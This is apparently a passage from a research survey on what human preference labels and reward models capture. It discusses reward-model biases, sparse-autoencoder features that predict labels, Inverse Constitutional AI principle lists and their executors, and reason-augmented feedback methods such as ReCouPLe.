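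To decide whether a feature makes an answer better, researchers need a standard from outside the reward model. Fein and colleagues used the correct solutions to maths problems, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority view of three people. In a third study, He and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.5, help to pick out explanations that seemed unrelated to quality. They found six suspected biases in one reward model, including a preference for padding and for assertive wording. Training that model on examples designed to counter these biases raised its score on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2 to 78.7. Most of that gain may have come from further training of any kind, since training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2.

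Another of the six suspected biases is a preference for answers that express uncertainty in numbers. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a bias when a reward model penalises uncertainty. Both can be right, because an answer that includes "80–90% confidence" is better if the writer has grounds for those numbers and worse if the writer made them up, and the wording may be the same in either case.

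## Finding the features that predict preference labels

Experiments on a reward model can show which features raise its scores, but not why annotators chose the answers they did. Researchers can study the annotators' choices more directly by looking for features of the answers that predict the labels.

### Choosing the attributes in advance

In the older approach, researchers first list attributes that might matter, such as length, politeness and humour. They score both answers in every pair on each attribute and fit a logistic regression to the differences:

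$$\Pr(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j\,\big[f_j(A) - f_j(B)\big]\Big),$$

where $f_j$ is an answer's score on attribute $j$, $\beta_j$ is the coefficient the regression estimates for that attribute, and $\alpha$ captures any tendency to pick A regardless of the attributes. Morris and colleagues fitted a similar formula to people's choices between homes, but they could vary the size of a home without changing its location. In ordinary chatbot answers, attributes tend to vary together.

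A feature's coefficient determines how much it changes the odds, which are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. Suppose humour has a coefficient of 0.5. Scoring one unit higher than B on humour then multiplies A's odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If A would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning, its odds rise from 1 to 1.65 and its chance rises to 62%. If A would otherwise have a 90% chance, its odds rise from 9 to 14.8, but its chance rises only to 94%.

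The regression can't identify a feature that the researchers didn't measure. Suppose annotators always choose the answer that states the dose limit, but the researchers measure only which answer is longer. If the longer answer states the limit in 80% of pairs, annotators choose it 80% of the time. Length then gets a large positive coefficient, although no annotator chose an answer for its length.

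Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report large gains from a short list of this kind. Using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, they gave reward models four extra inputs for each answer: its length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. AUC is the chance that a model gives answer A better odds of winning in a randomly drawn pair that A won than in one that A lost, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding only the toxicity score raised AUC to 0.80, while similarity alone raised it to 0.79, length to 0.77 and refusal to 0.76.

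These gains are surprising because each feature looks almost the same in preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal rates are both around 72–73%. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features matter in combination, which is possible. Suppose every pair contains one refusal, half the requests are harmful, and annotators choose the refusal only when the request is harmful. Refusals then make up half of the preferred answers and half of the rejected ones, so every label can be predicted from refusal and the kind of request together, even though refusal alone has no predictive value.

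But the reward models already had the text from which Oprea and Bâra computed the four features, so some of the gain may reflect weak baseline models. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.789 for a text-only reward model on a filtered version of the same dataset.

### Letting an autoencoder propose the features

Movva and colleagues looked for features that nobody had thought to list. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each pair of answers, A and B, they subtracted B's embedding from A's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in an average pair. A feature has a positive value if A has more of it, a negative value if B has more, and zero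 if it doesn't distinguish the two.

SARM's autoencoder had 65,536 features, but it represented single answers, and two answers to the same prompt seem to differ in far fewer ways. Using 128 features instead of 32 did not improve predictions of the labels, and a smaller share of the features were both distinct from one another and reliably describable. The 32 features still aren't a complete list, because on one dataset 72 of the 128 features were distinct, compared with 24 of the 32.

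To name a feature, the researchers take five pairs in which it has a large value and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the answers. They then check the description on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. For each pair, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, marks whether the description fits answer A better, answer B better, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers generate five descriptions of each feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation could easily be due to chance.

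On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this check. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, only 4.9 passed. However, the check is easy to pass, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity was 0.33. Even a perfect description would probably score below 1, because the marks can take only three values, but many of the names must be rough. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading the examples.

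The last step is a regression for each named feature:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps the regression from crediting a feature with an effect that is really due to length. The researchers write that raising $z_j$ by one standard deviation multiplies the "log-odds" by $e^{\beta_j}$, but this is a slip. It multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$ and adds $\beta_j$ to the log-odds. In an evenly matched pair the log-odds are zero, so multiplying them by any number would leave the chance at 50%.

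They also report a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. This is A's win rate when A has more of the feature minus its win rate when B has more, at equal length. The order of the answers is random, so a change of +20 percentage points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time and the other about 40%.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's "measurable preferences", the features that vary between the two answers in a pair, from its "expressed preferences", the features that predict which answer wins. Measurable preferences describe the answers rather than anyone's attitudes, so researchers can find them before collecting any labels. If both answers in every pair stated the dose limit, annotators might care about it more than anything else, but their labels could not show it.

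The features that predict preference labels depend heavily on where the answers come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Annotators for both datasets had the same instruction, to start conversations with a chatbot about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which the developers had prompted to write four answers with "diverse values". Those answers have a fairly uniform style but differ in topic, such as whether they stress luxury, community or the environment. An analyst who looked only at the labels could mistake this difference between the answers for a difference between the annotators, and conclude that one group cares about tone and the other about topics.

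### How much of the labels the features predict

The researchers compared the 32 features with a regression on the full embedding differences and with a reward model built from a small Llama 3.2 model. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions, because correctness may dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between chatbot answers, and the Reddit labels come from votes on people's comments.

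| Dataset | AUC, 32 features | AUC, full embeddings | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

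On LMArena, a few features predict votes almost as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF, they do little better than guessing, although the reward model predicts the labels quite well.

Annotators' own explanations provide further evidence. For part of Community Alignment, annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer, and the autoencoder never used these explanations. The researchers had GPT-5 compare 5,000 of them with the four features most active in the same pair. Annotators mentioned at least one of the four in 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

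This result has two weaknesses. First, the instructions to GPT-5 state that "directionality does not matter", so if the feature is "does not discuss AI" and an annotator writes that she liked the discussion of AI, that counts as a match. Second, an active feature usually concerns something that at least one answer discusses, while an inactive one may concern something that neither mentions. An annotator who describes the answer she chose is therefore more likely to mention an active feature, whether or not it affected her choice. So even if annotators knew their own reasons perfectly, the test would show that the features describe things annotators notice, but not that the regression gives each feature the right sign or size.

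The researchers also asked three outside machine learning specialists to rate the 47 strongest predictors across five datasets. The specialists found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. In a separate comparison, 43 of the 50 leading features predicted labels after controlling for length and the other features. For Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model write principles directly from the pairs, 28 of 50 did.

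### One feature, opposite preferences

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which answer had more of each in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour answers that stress harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavour them. An informal tone helps an answer on LMArena but hurts it in PRISM more than any other feature they compared.

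A holist about reasons would expect a joke to count for an answer in one setting and against it in another. But these datasets also have different judges, so the results don't show that any one person's reasons change with the setting. Either way, a developer who combines the datasets may miss the effect of jokes. If jokes add ten points in one dataset and subtract ten in another of the same size, they will appear to have no effect in the combined labels.

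Annotators also disagree within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, the strongest negative predictor is writing an answer in paragraphs rather than with a list, which is associated with a 48-point drop in win rate. Many annotators labelled enough pairs for the researchers to estimate how this preference varies between people, and they estimate that about 18% prefer paragraphs. Adjusting the coefficient for paragraphs to each person, using 16 of that person's conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by 1.1%.

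### Reversing the labels on refusals

The strongest predictor on LMArena is refusing the user's request, which is associated with a win rate 31 points lower. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answers were often unsafe.

They then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, making the refusal the preferred answer, and trained a new reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions in a benchmark called RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% right, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as maths, hardly changed. LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots, and swapping the same 1,000 labels moved the ratings of 16 out of 30 models by at least 50 points.

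Because the researchers changed the labels and measured the effect, this is good evidence that those labels caused much of the reward model's poor performance on safety. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 described the feature accurately, because the researchers selected the pairs by the feature's numerical value and would have selected the same ones with a bad description.

The experiment also doesn't show why people voted as they did. A voter might resent being refused, or might want the content that the other chatbot supplied. Answers that avoid sexual content also tend to lose on LMArena, by 14 points, and this did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. So a dislike of refusals can't be the whole explanation, and some voters probably did want the content. When the researchers reversed the labels, they replaced these voters' judgement of which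 answer was better with their own. That may well be justified, but only by reasons from outside the data.

### From a predictor to a reason

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of their features affects people's preferences. In the October 2025 version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they wrote that the change in win rate measures how a feature "affects" the predicted win rate. In the 2026 version, they replaced "affects" with "relates to". They add that a model can learn a feature from the labels even if the feature had no effect on the annotators.

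In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in a chatbot's training data. They rewrote 5% of the example answers that the chatbot first learned to imitate. Then, for 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they added pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The chatbot picked up every trait, though the imitation stage may account for part of the effect. An analyst would have found that cheerfulness predicted the labels in those pairs, even though no annotator had preferred it.

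In real data from Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. At equal length, such an answer wins only about a third of the time. Indifference to the environment is unlikely to be the main reason, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Movva and colleagues instead conclude from the pairs that answers that raised sustainability lost because it wasn't relevant to what people had asked. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. A beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

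Other features in the same dataset support this. Answers do better when they don't emphasise community ties (+20 points), technological solutions (+19) or economics (+14), and worse when they focus on luxury (−10). The annotators are more likely to have disliked answers that forced a theme onto an ordinary question than to have objected to all four themes. The developers had encouraged such answers by asking for diverse values. The strongest positive predictor (+36 points) is giving practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or philosophical one.

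Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect of sustainability, however, because the effect varies with annotators' politics and country by more than chance would predict. If annotators had objected only to the change of subject, those of all political views should have objected about equally, unless politics also affects what they regard as a change of subject. Sustainability also seems to help predict the labels even when directness is taken into account. When the researchers put the ten strongest features from this dataset into one regression, each still predicted the labels.

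Labels on different prompts would help to separate these explanations. If users asked how to cut their household emissions, annotators who cared only about relevance should favour answers about sustainability, while annotators who disliked the topic should still reject them. The regression would need a term combining sustainability with relevance, so that the effect of mentioning sustainability could depend on the question. Without such prompts, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when the user had asked about it.

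The regression found a real pattern, but the pattern's name was misleading as a reason. The losing answers did talk about sustainability, and this predicted that they would lose. But the annotators' reason for rejecting them was probably closer to "it doesn't answer my question", which depends on both the prompt and the answer. The researchers worked this out by reading the pairs and thinking about who the annotators were.

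### What the features leave unexplained

The features predict preference labels with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. Someone who thinks that people often prefer things for reasons they can't put into words might point to this gap, since the reward model uses a signal in the text that the named features don't capture.

However, about two-thirds of that difference comes from replacing a reward model with a simple formula applied to embeddings, not from the 32 features. The regression on full embeddings, which uses no autoencoder or feature names, reaches only 0.703. A simple formula could easily miss factual accuracy, even though accuracy is among the easiest reasons to state. It also can't give a feature a different weight for each prompt. When the researchers added terms that combine the prompt with the answer, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. In that dataset,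 answers that help with violent or illegal requests tend to lose, and whether an answer gives such help depends partly on the request.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) provides better evidence that some of what predicts preference labels is hard to describe. The researchers used the same design of autoencoder on 27,734 pairs, with labels from three language models acting as judges. Of the autoencoder's 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed a check, and all 32 together predicted the judges' labels with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the labels from the prompt and both answers, and extracted 32 features from the network. These features predicted the labels better, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of them had descriptions that passed the check.

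The features that predicted best were therefore the hardest to describe. This resembles the patterns argument, where there is something to learn but perhaps no way to state it. But Wedgwood and colleagues asked a language model for a short phrase based on five examples, and a feature that fails this test might still have a longer description. "Refuses when the request is harmful and complies otherwise" needs two conditions, and five examples might show only one of them. The neural network could also use the prompt and combine features in complicated ways, while the original autoencoder received only the difference between the answers. The judges were language models, so the results might differ for people's labels.

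Even the reward model is far from predicting preferences perfectly. Some of the remaining error must come from inconsistency, since annotators don't always make the same choice when they see a pair again. But some may come from reasons that only a minority holds, as with the low-income students who wanted to hear about the grant. One Community Alignment annotator preferred an answer about nightlife in a Brazilian city and wrote, "I love the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter". Across the dataset, recommending unusual places lowers an answer's win rate by seven points, so the regression counts this annotator's reason for choosing the answer as a point against it.

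## Turning preference data into written principles and a decision rule

A regression on named features produces a table of coefficients. Researchers can also have a language model write principles, such as "select the more polite answer", and check whether a judge who followed them would make the annotators' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, ICAI. It reverses Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. ICAI starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that fits them.

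### From labels to a list

The aim is to find the list $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that maximises

$$\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big),$$

where $p_o$ is the original set of labels and $p_M(c)$ is the set that a language model $M$ produces when it judges the same pairs using the list. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. Since $M$ is part of the formula, the best list for one model need not be the best for another.

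The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads two answers and the label, and proposes several principles that would explain the choice. It sees one pair at a time.
2. A clustering program compares the principles' embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes most near-duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is not relevant.
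5. The program compares these votes with the labels. It drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, then keeps the $n$ principles with the most correct votes after subtracting incorrect ones.

The last step favors principles that apply to many pairs. On 400 pairs, a principle that applies to 4 and is right on all of them has a net score of 4. A principle that applies to 320 and is right on 60% of them gets 192 right and 128 wrong, for a net score of 64.

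To check the finished list, the researchers give it to a model and see how many labels the model reproduces. Kostolansky's (2024) thesis, also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extracts principles from preference data too but, according to Findeis and colleagues, leaves out this check.

### What the lists recover

Findeis and colleagues first used labels whose reasons they knew, creating 30 pairs from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A model given the extracted list of principles reproduced 86.7% of the labels on average. Without testing and filtering, and with principles chosen at random from the groups, it reproduced only 51.7%, about the same as guessing. The model's untested explanations were therefore of little use. The researchers extracted and checked each list on the same 30 pairs, so this experiment doesn't show that the lists would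 work on new pairs.

For a harder test, they used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot answers. They extracted lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced the labels about as well with a list as without one. Then they reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists.

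Without reading any principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels, which means it matched about 73% of the real ones. So a model given a list of principles may reproduce most of the real labels with very little help from the list. The reversed labels are a better test because the model's own preferences usually favour the other answer. But Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can give the model an "opposite persona", so that it picks the worse answer even in pairs that none of the principles covers.

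They also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 principles, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. One principle was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". On data from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena), it applied to 97.1% of pairs and agreed with 57.1% of the labels.

Few voters would give that as their reason. A principle favouring the "more concise and structured" answer agreed with 42.9% of the labels, so the two principles probably measure much the same thing in opposite directions. If the first had said "more thorough", it might have fitted the labels equally well and sounded like praise. The labels support a link between preference and length, but the model that wrote the principle added the criticism in "overly".

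### When principles disagree

Suppose a user asks for a short cover letter. Answer A is detailed and full of examples but too long, while Answer B keeps to the length she asked for. A list extracted from earlier labels contains three principles:

| Principle | How often it matched earlier labels | Which answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more detailed answer | 60% | A |
| Select the answer with more specific examples | 60% | A |
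| Select the answer that keeps to the requested length | 65% | B |

A wins by two to one if we count votes, but B wins if we follow the most accurate principle that applies. The list doesn't include a way to choose between these methods, so it isn't yet a rule for deciding between answers.

We could try to weigh the principles by their accuracy. A principle that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and one that is right 65% of the time multiplies them by $0.65/0.35 \approx 1.86$. If the three make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are

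$$\frac{1.5 \times 1.5}{1.86} \approx 1.21,$$

which gives A a 55% chance of being the preferred answer. But detailed answers usually contain more examples. If the first two principles always vote together, they are really one piece of evidence, and the odds fall to $1.5/1.86 \approx 0.81$. B then has the 55% chance. So before we can weigh reasons, we have to decide how many there are, and a list of sentences doesn't settle that.

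Someone might also say that detail beyond the requested length isn't a merit at all. On that view, A has no merit that needs to be outweighed. This is a holist's way of deciding the case, because whether detail counts in an answer's favour depends on what the user requested. A language model that reads the list and both answers might decide in any of these ways, and we couldn't tell which from its one-letter verdict.

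### Five ways of applying the same list

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the choice of method matters. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor turns the list into a final verdict. Their annotator is a language model, so we call it the voting model and keep "annotator" for people.

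A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those on which it favours the preferred answer. For an executor $E$ that predicts $\hat{y}_i^{E}$ on pair $i$, whose real label is $y_i$, reconstruction accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{E} = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Replacing $y_i$ with a second executor's prediction gives the agreement between the two executors.

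The researchers used three datasets, AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they selected up to 30 principles and compared five executors. One was a language model that read the list of principles and the answers. The other four used only the principles' votes: a majority vote, a priority vote that follows the most accurate applicable principle, a single decision tree, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They also developed a refined version of the method called ICAI+.

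| Executor | ICAI, training pairs | ICAI, new pairs | ICAI+, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Majority vote did best on the training pairs because the researchers had chosen the principles to maximise its accuracy on them. On new pairs, with unrefined principles, majority vote's accuracy fell by nearly nine points and the language model did better.

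With those unrefined principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same verdict on 73.4% of new pairs and opposite verdicts on 26.6%. There are only two possible labels, so exactly one of the two methods was right whenever they disagreed. The language model was 3.8 points more accurate, so it was right and the majority vote wrong on 15.2% of all pairs, and the reverse was true on 11.4%. A reader comparing only the accuracy figures could easily miss how often changing the executor changes the verdict.

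The single tree did poorly partly for a mathematical reason. A decision tree checks one principle at a time and branches on its vote. Suppose 29 principles each vote for A or B, and the tree must always return the majority choice. A branch can end in A only after at least 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could give B the majority. At most 14 votes are then unchecked, so each endpoint covers at most $2^{14}$ patterns of votes. A has a majority in $2^{28}$ patterns, so the tree needs at least $2^{28}/2^{14}$, or 16,384, endpoints for A alone.

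A tree needs only 59 endpoints to represent a priority vote, since it can go down the list of principles and stop at the first one that applies. A tree small enough to read is therefore likely to resemble a priority vote. With refined principles, the trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of new pairs. So a developer who chooses a small tree because it is readable may end up with a ranking of reasons even if annotators were adding up many small merits.

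None of the five executors judged the pairs without the principles, so the figures don't show how much of the language model's 64.5% comes from the list and how much from preferences it already had. Clifford and colleagues think that when principles are vague or narrow, the language model fills the gaps with its own standards, which can raise accuracy while making the list a worse explanation.

### Principles with exceptions

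Many of the unrefined principles were very narrow, such as one favouring answers with more specific hashtags. ICAI+ tests each proposed principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops it early if its coverage or accuracy is too low. If its accuracy is mediocre, typically between 55% and 65%, a language model rewrites the principle using examples where it succeeds and examples where it fails.

The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favours specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", and another favours complete and correct information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". In a separate comparison, majority votes using only rewritten principles did better than votes using principles that passed the filter unchanged, so filtering alone doesn't explain the improvement.

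The exception about brevity would settle the cover letter case, because the principle about detail would no longer count in favour of A. Once the principles included some of the conditions under which a feature's weight changes, agreement between the language model and majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The language model could weigh each case afresh, but its lead in accuracy over a simple count of principles shrank to 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. This gives some support to the generalist reply to holism, that a list can allow a feature's weight to change if it also states when.

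The 64.6% figure leaves many choices unexplained, which a particularist could cite, but the experiment can't separate inconsistent labels from choices that depended on a condition nobody wrote down. The language model's earlier lead isn't good evidence for particularism either, because the model read the full answers, while the majority vote used only 30 votes.

LightGBM can learn that one principle matters only when another applies, yet with refined principles it was no more accurate than majority vote. The annotators' reasons may rarely have interacted in this way, or LightGBM may have had too little data to find the interactions. The researchers had only 520 to 800 training pairs per dataset, and 30 principles form 435 pairs of principles.

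The exceptions also bring back evaluative words. An executor has to decide when detail is "excessive", which is close to the question the list was supposed to settle. Cullity found the same difficulty with "innocuous enjoyment". One rewritten principle favours accurate, practical instructions, and its exception hardly differs from the rule, since the judge should favour accuracy when the instructions' correctness is the main concern.

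The exceptions don't seem to have made the principles clearer, since different models applied the refined principles about as consistently as the unrefined ones. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they chose the same answer 72.2% of the time for unrefined principles and 73.0% for refined ones, a difference too small to count as an improvement. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 73.0% as the figure for unrefined principles.) Agreement about whether a principle applied at all fell slightly, from 82.8% to 80.9%.

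When one model applied the same unrefined principles twice, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models comes from real differences in interpretation. By subtraction, though, switching to a different model adds only about 8 points to the 20 points of disagreement a model has with itself. The larger problem seems to be the wording of the principles or the models' inconsistency in applying it.

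### Different lists that fit the same labels

Clifford and colleagues compared two models' unrefined lists of principles on PRISM. DeepSeek's list included showing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more, giving detailed cleaning steps and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. Using their own lists, DeepSeek reproduced 65.7% of the labels on new pairs and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. The researchers chose this example because the accuracies were so close.

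Both lists could be true. PRISM's labels come from many people, some of whom may have wanted sympathy and others practical help. Two principles can also describe the same feature in different words, as "thorough" and "lacking brevity" might. People can have reasons for their preferences even if there is more than one correct way to state them.

A principle about recipe failures can't explain many choices in a dataset that is mostly about values and controversial subjects. A simpler explanation of the similar scores is that both models already had ordinary preferences and relied on them whenever the list didn't help. When the researchers replaced each model's judgement with a majority vote, DeepSeek's list still reproduced 65.2% of the labels, but GPT-4o-mini's reproduced only 60.8%. With 400 test pairs, chance could account for much of that gap, but it suggests that the lists are less evenly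 matched than the first comparison implies. Researchers could test how much the lists matter by swapping them between the two models. If neither model's accuracy changed much, the lists weren't contributing much to it.

The lists might also be rationalisations. In the first step of ICAI, a language model is told which answer won and then explains why, much as people in the choice blindness experiments justified choices they had never made. The later steps discard explanations that don't predict other labels, a check nobody applied to those people's justifications. This helps, but in the experiment with reversed labels, the model explained the opposite of the choices people had made, and the resulting lists passed a test on new pairs even though their principles were nobody's reasons for choosing.

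On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring answers that are "overly general and vague" matched only 30.4% of the real labels where it applied, so it would match 69.6% of those labels if they were reversed. It would predict the reversed labels because annotators tended to reject vague answers. A list of principles that predicts the labels well has therefore found a pattern in the choices, but that pattern could be the opposite of the annotators' reason for choosing, or a side effect of it.

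Findeis and colleagues say that their method can't show that annotators used any of the principles. They mention the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for several quite different models fitting the same data equally well. On the real AlpacaEval labels, three of their six runs produced a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers, and one of the six produced a principle favouring concise ones. Each run used a different random sample of pairs, so some of this variation may come from the samples.

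The risk is greater when the subject is a group of people. PRISM found that annotators born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high. Findeis and colleagues extracted lists from 30 of that group's choices, and the lists suggested that its members liked concise answers. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested the lists on the same 30 choices used to produce them. They warn that several explanations will fit a group's preferences, so someone could pick the one that suits a prejudice.

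Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation of each choice misses much of what goes into a complex decision. They therefore have a language model debate each comparison as several personas with competing rationales, and then extract principles from the debate. They apply these principles using both language-model judges and decision trees. On two benchmarks of creative work, their method predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods and than prompting a model to deliberate.

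Debate could help with the cover letter. One persona might defend the detail in A while another insists on the length limit, and their exchange could yield a principle for when each matters. Debate could also bring out a minority's reasons that a single explanation would omit. But the personas' rationales are still a model's guesses about why someone else chose as they did. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the lists their method produced. This is weak evidence that the lists are more faithful, since a model may favour a fuller and more balanced list even if the person who made the choice had only one thing in mind.

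## Asking for reasons along with the comparison

A developer could ask annotators why they chose as they did, instead of having a language model guess. The dataset would then hold a rationale with each label. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* why this extra information might matter, although they themselves suggest learning evaluative concepts partly from language models.

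### Why a ranking may not be enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, because we can know that someone ranks A above B without knowing what she values in A. On their account, people construct preferences out of reasons and values. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and humour, then weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. A label records only the decision. They argue that without knowing the earlier steps, we are unlikely to predict her preferences between new options in ways she would endorse.

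They also doubt that a list of observable features could replace her evaluations. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what other people have published, and whether an act is helpful depends on the goals of the person being helped. So "it's more novel" may be a good reason for preferring a paper but of little use to a program that sees only the two papers.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that choices reflect other influences as well as values, so a system that learns from choices can mistake an addiction for a value. It also criticises free text because text alone doesn't specify what values are or how they are structured. That objection applies to written rationales too. An annotator who writes "B felt off" might be expressing a value or a passing mood.

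The practical objections are that rationales cost money, are often vague, and may be invented afterwards. People in the choice blindness experiments justified choices they had never made, and the students who had to explain their taste in jam rated the jams differently. Invented reasons can also get into training data. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict judgments in criminal cases from rationales written by a "teacher" model. The teacher's input included the court's judgment, and in early experiments the teacher worked backwards from it.

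How much harm an invented reason does depends on what the developer wants it for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reasons can justify people's actions even if they don't cause them. If an annotator picks the painkiller answer A for its shortness but writes "A gives the limit", a reward model would do better to learn from the reason she wrote than from her actual one. But if an invented reason is also false about the answer, training on it would make the reward model worse.

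### How a stated reason separates two features

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, start from the problem that different feature weights can fit the same labels. An annotator is teaching a robot to fetch a box big enough for some toys. In every comparison, she prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Her labels don't show how much size and colour each contribute to that preference, so the robot may later pick a small red box over a large blue one. If she adds "because it's larger", colour should contribute nothing, and the large blue box scores higher.

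Their method, ReCouPLe, builds this into training. One network represents each clip of the robot's movements as a vector $\phi$, and a language model turns the stated reason into a vector $\psi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Each part contributes to the clip's score. Training pushes the first part to predict the label by itself. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the remainder's contributions to the two clips' scores.

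Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. They compared ReCouPLe with a model trained on labels alone and with a simpler method. Like ReCouPLe, the simpler method trains the model to score the preferred clip higher along the reason's direction, but it does not constrain the remainder. The table gives the average share of pairs that each model got right after the swap.

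| Training | Numerical input, 2 tasks | Numerical input, 4 tasks | Camera images, 2 tasks | Camera images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reasons, simpler method | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| Reasons, strict ReCouPLe | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

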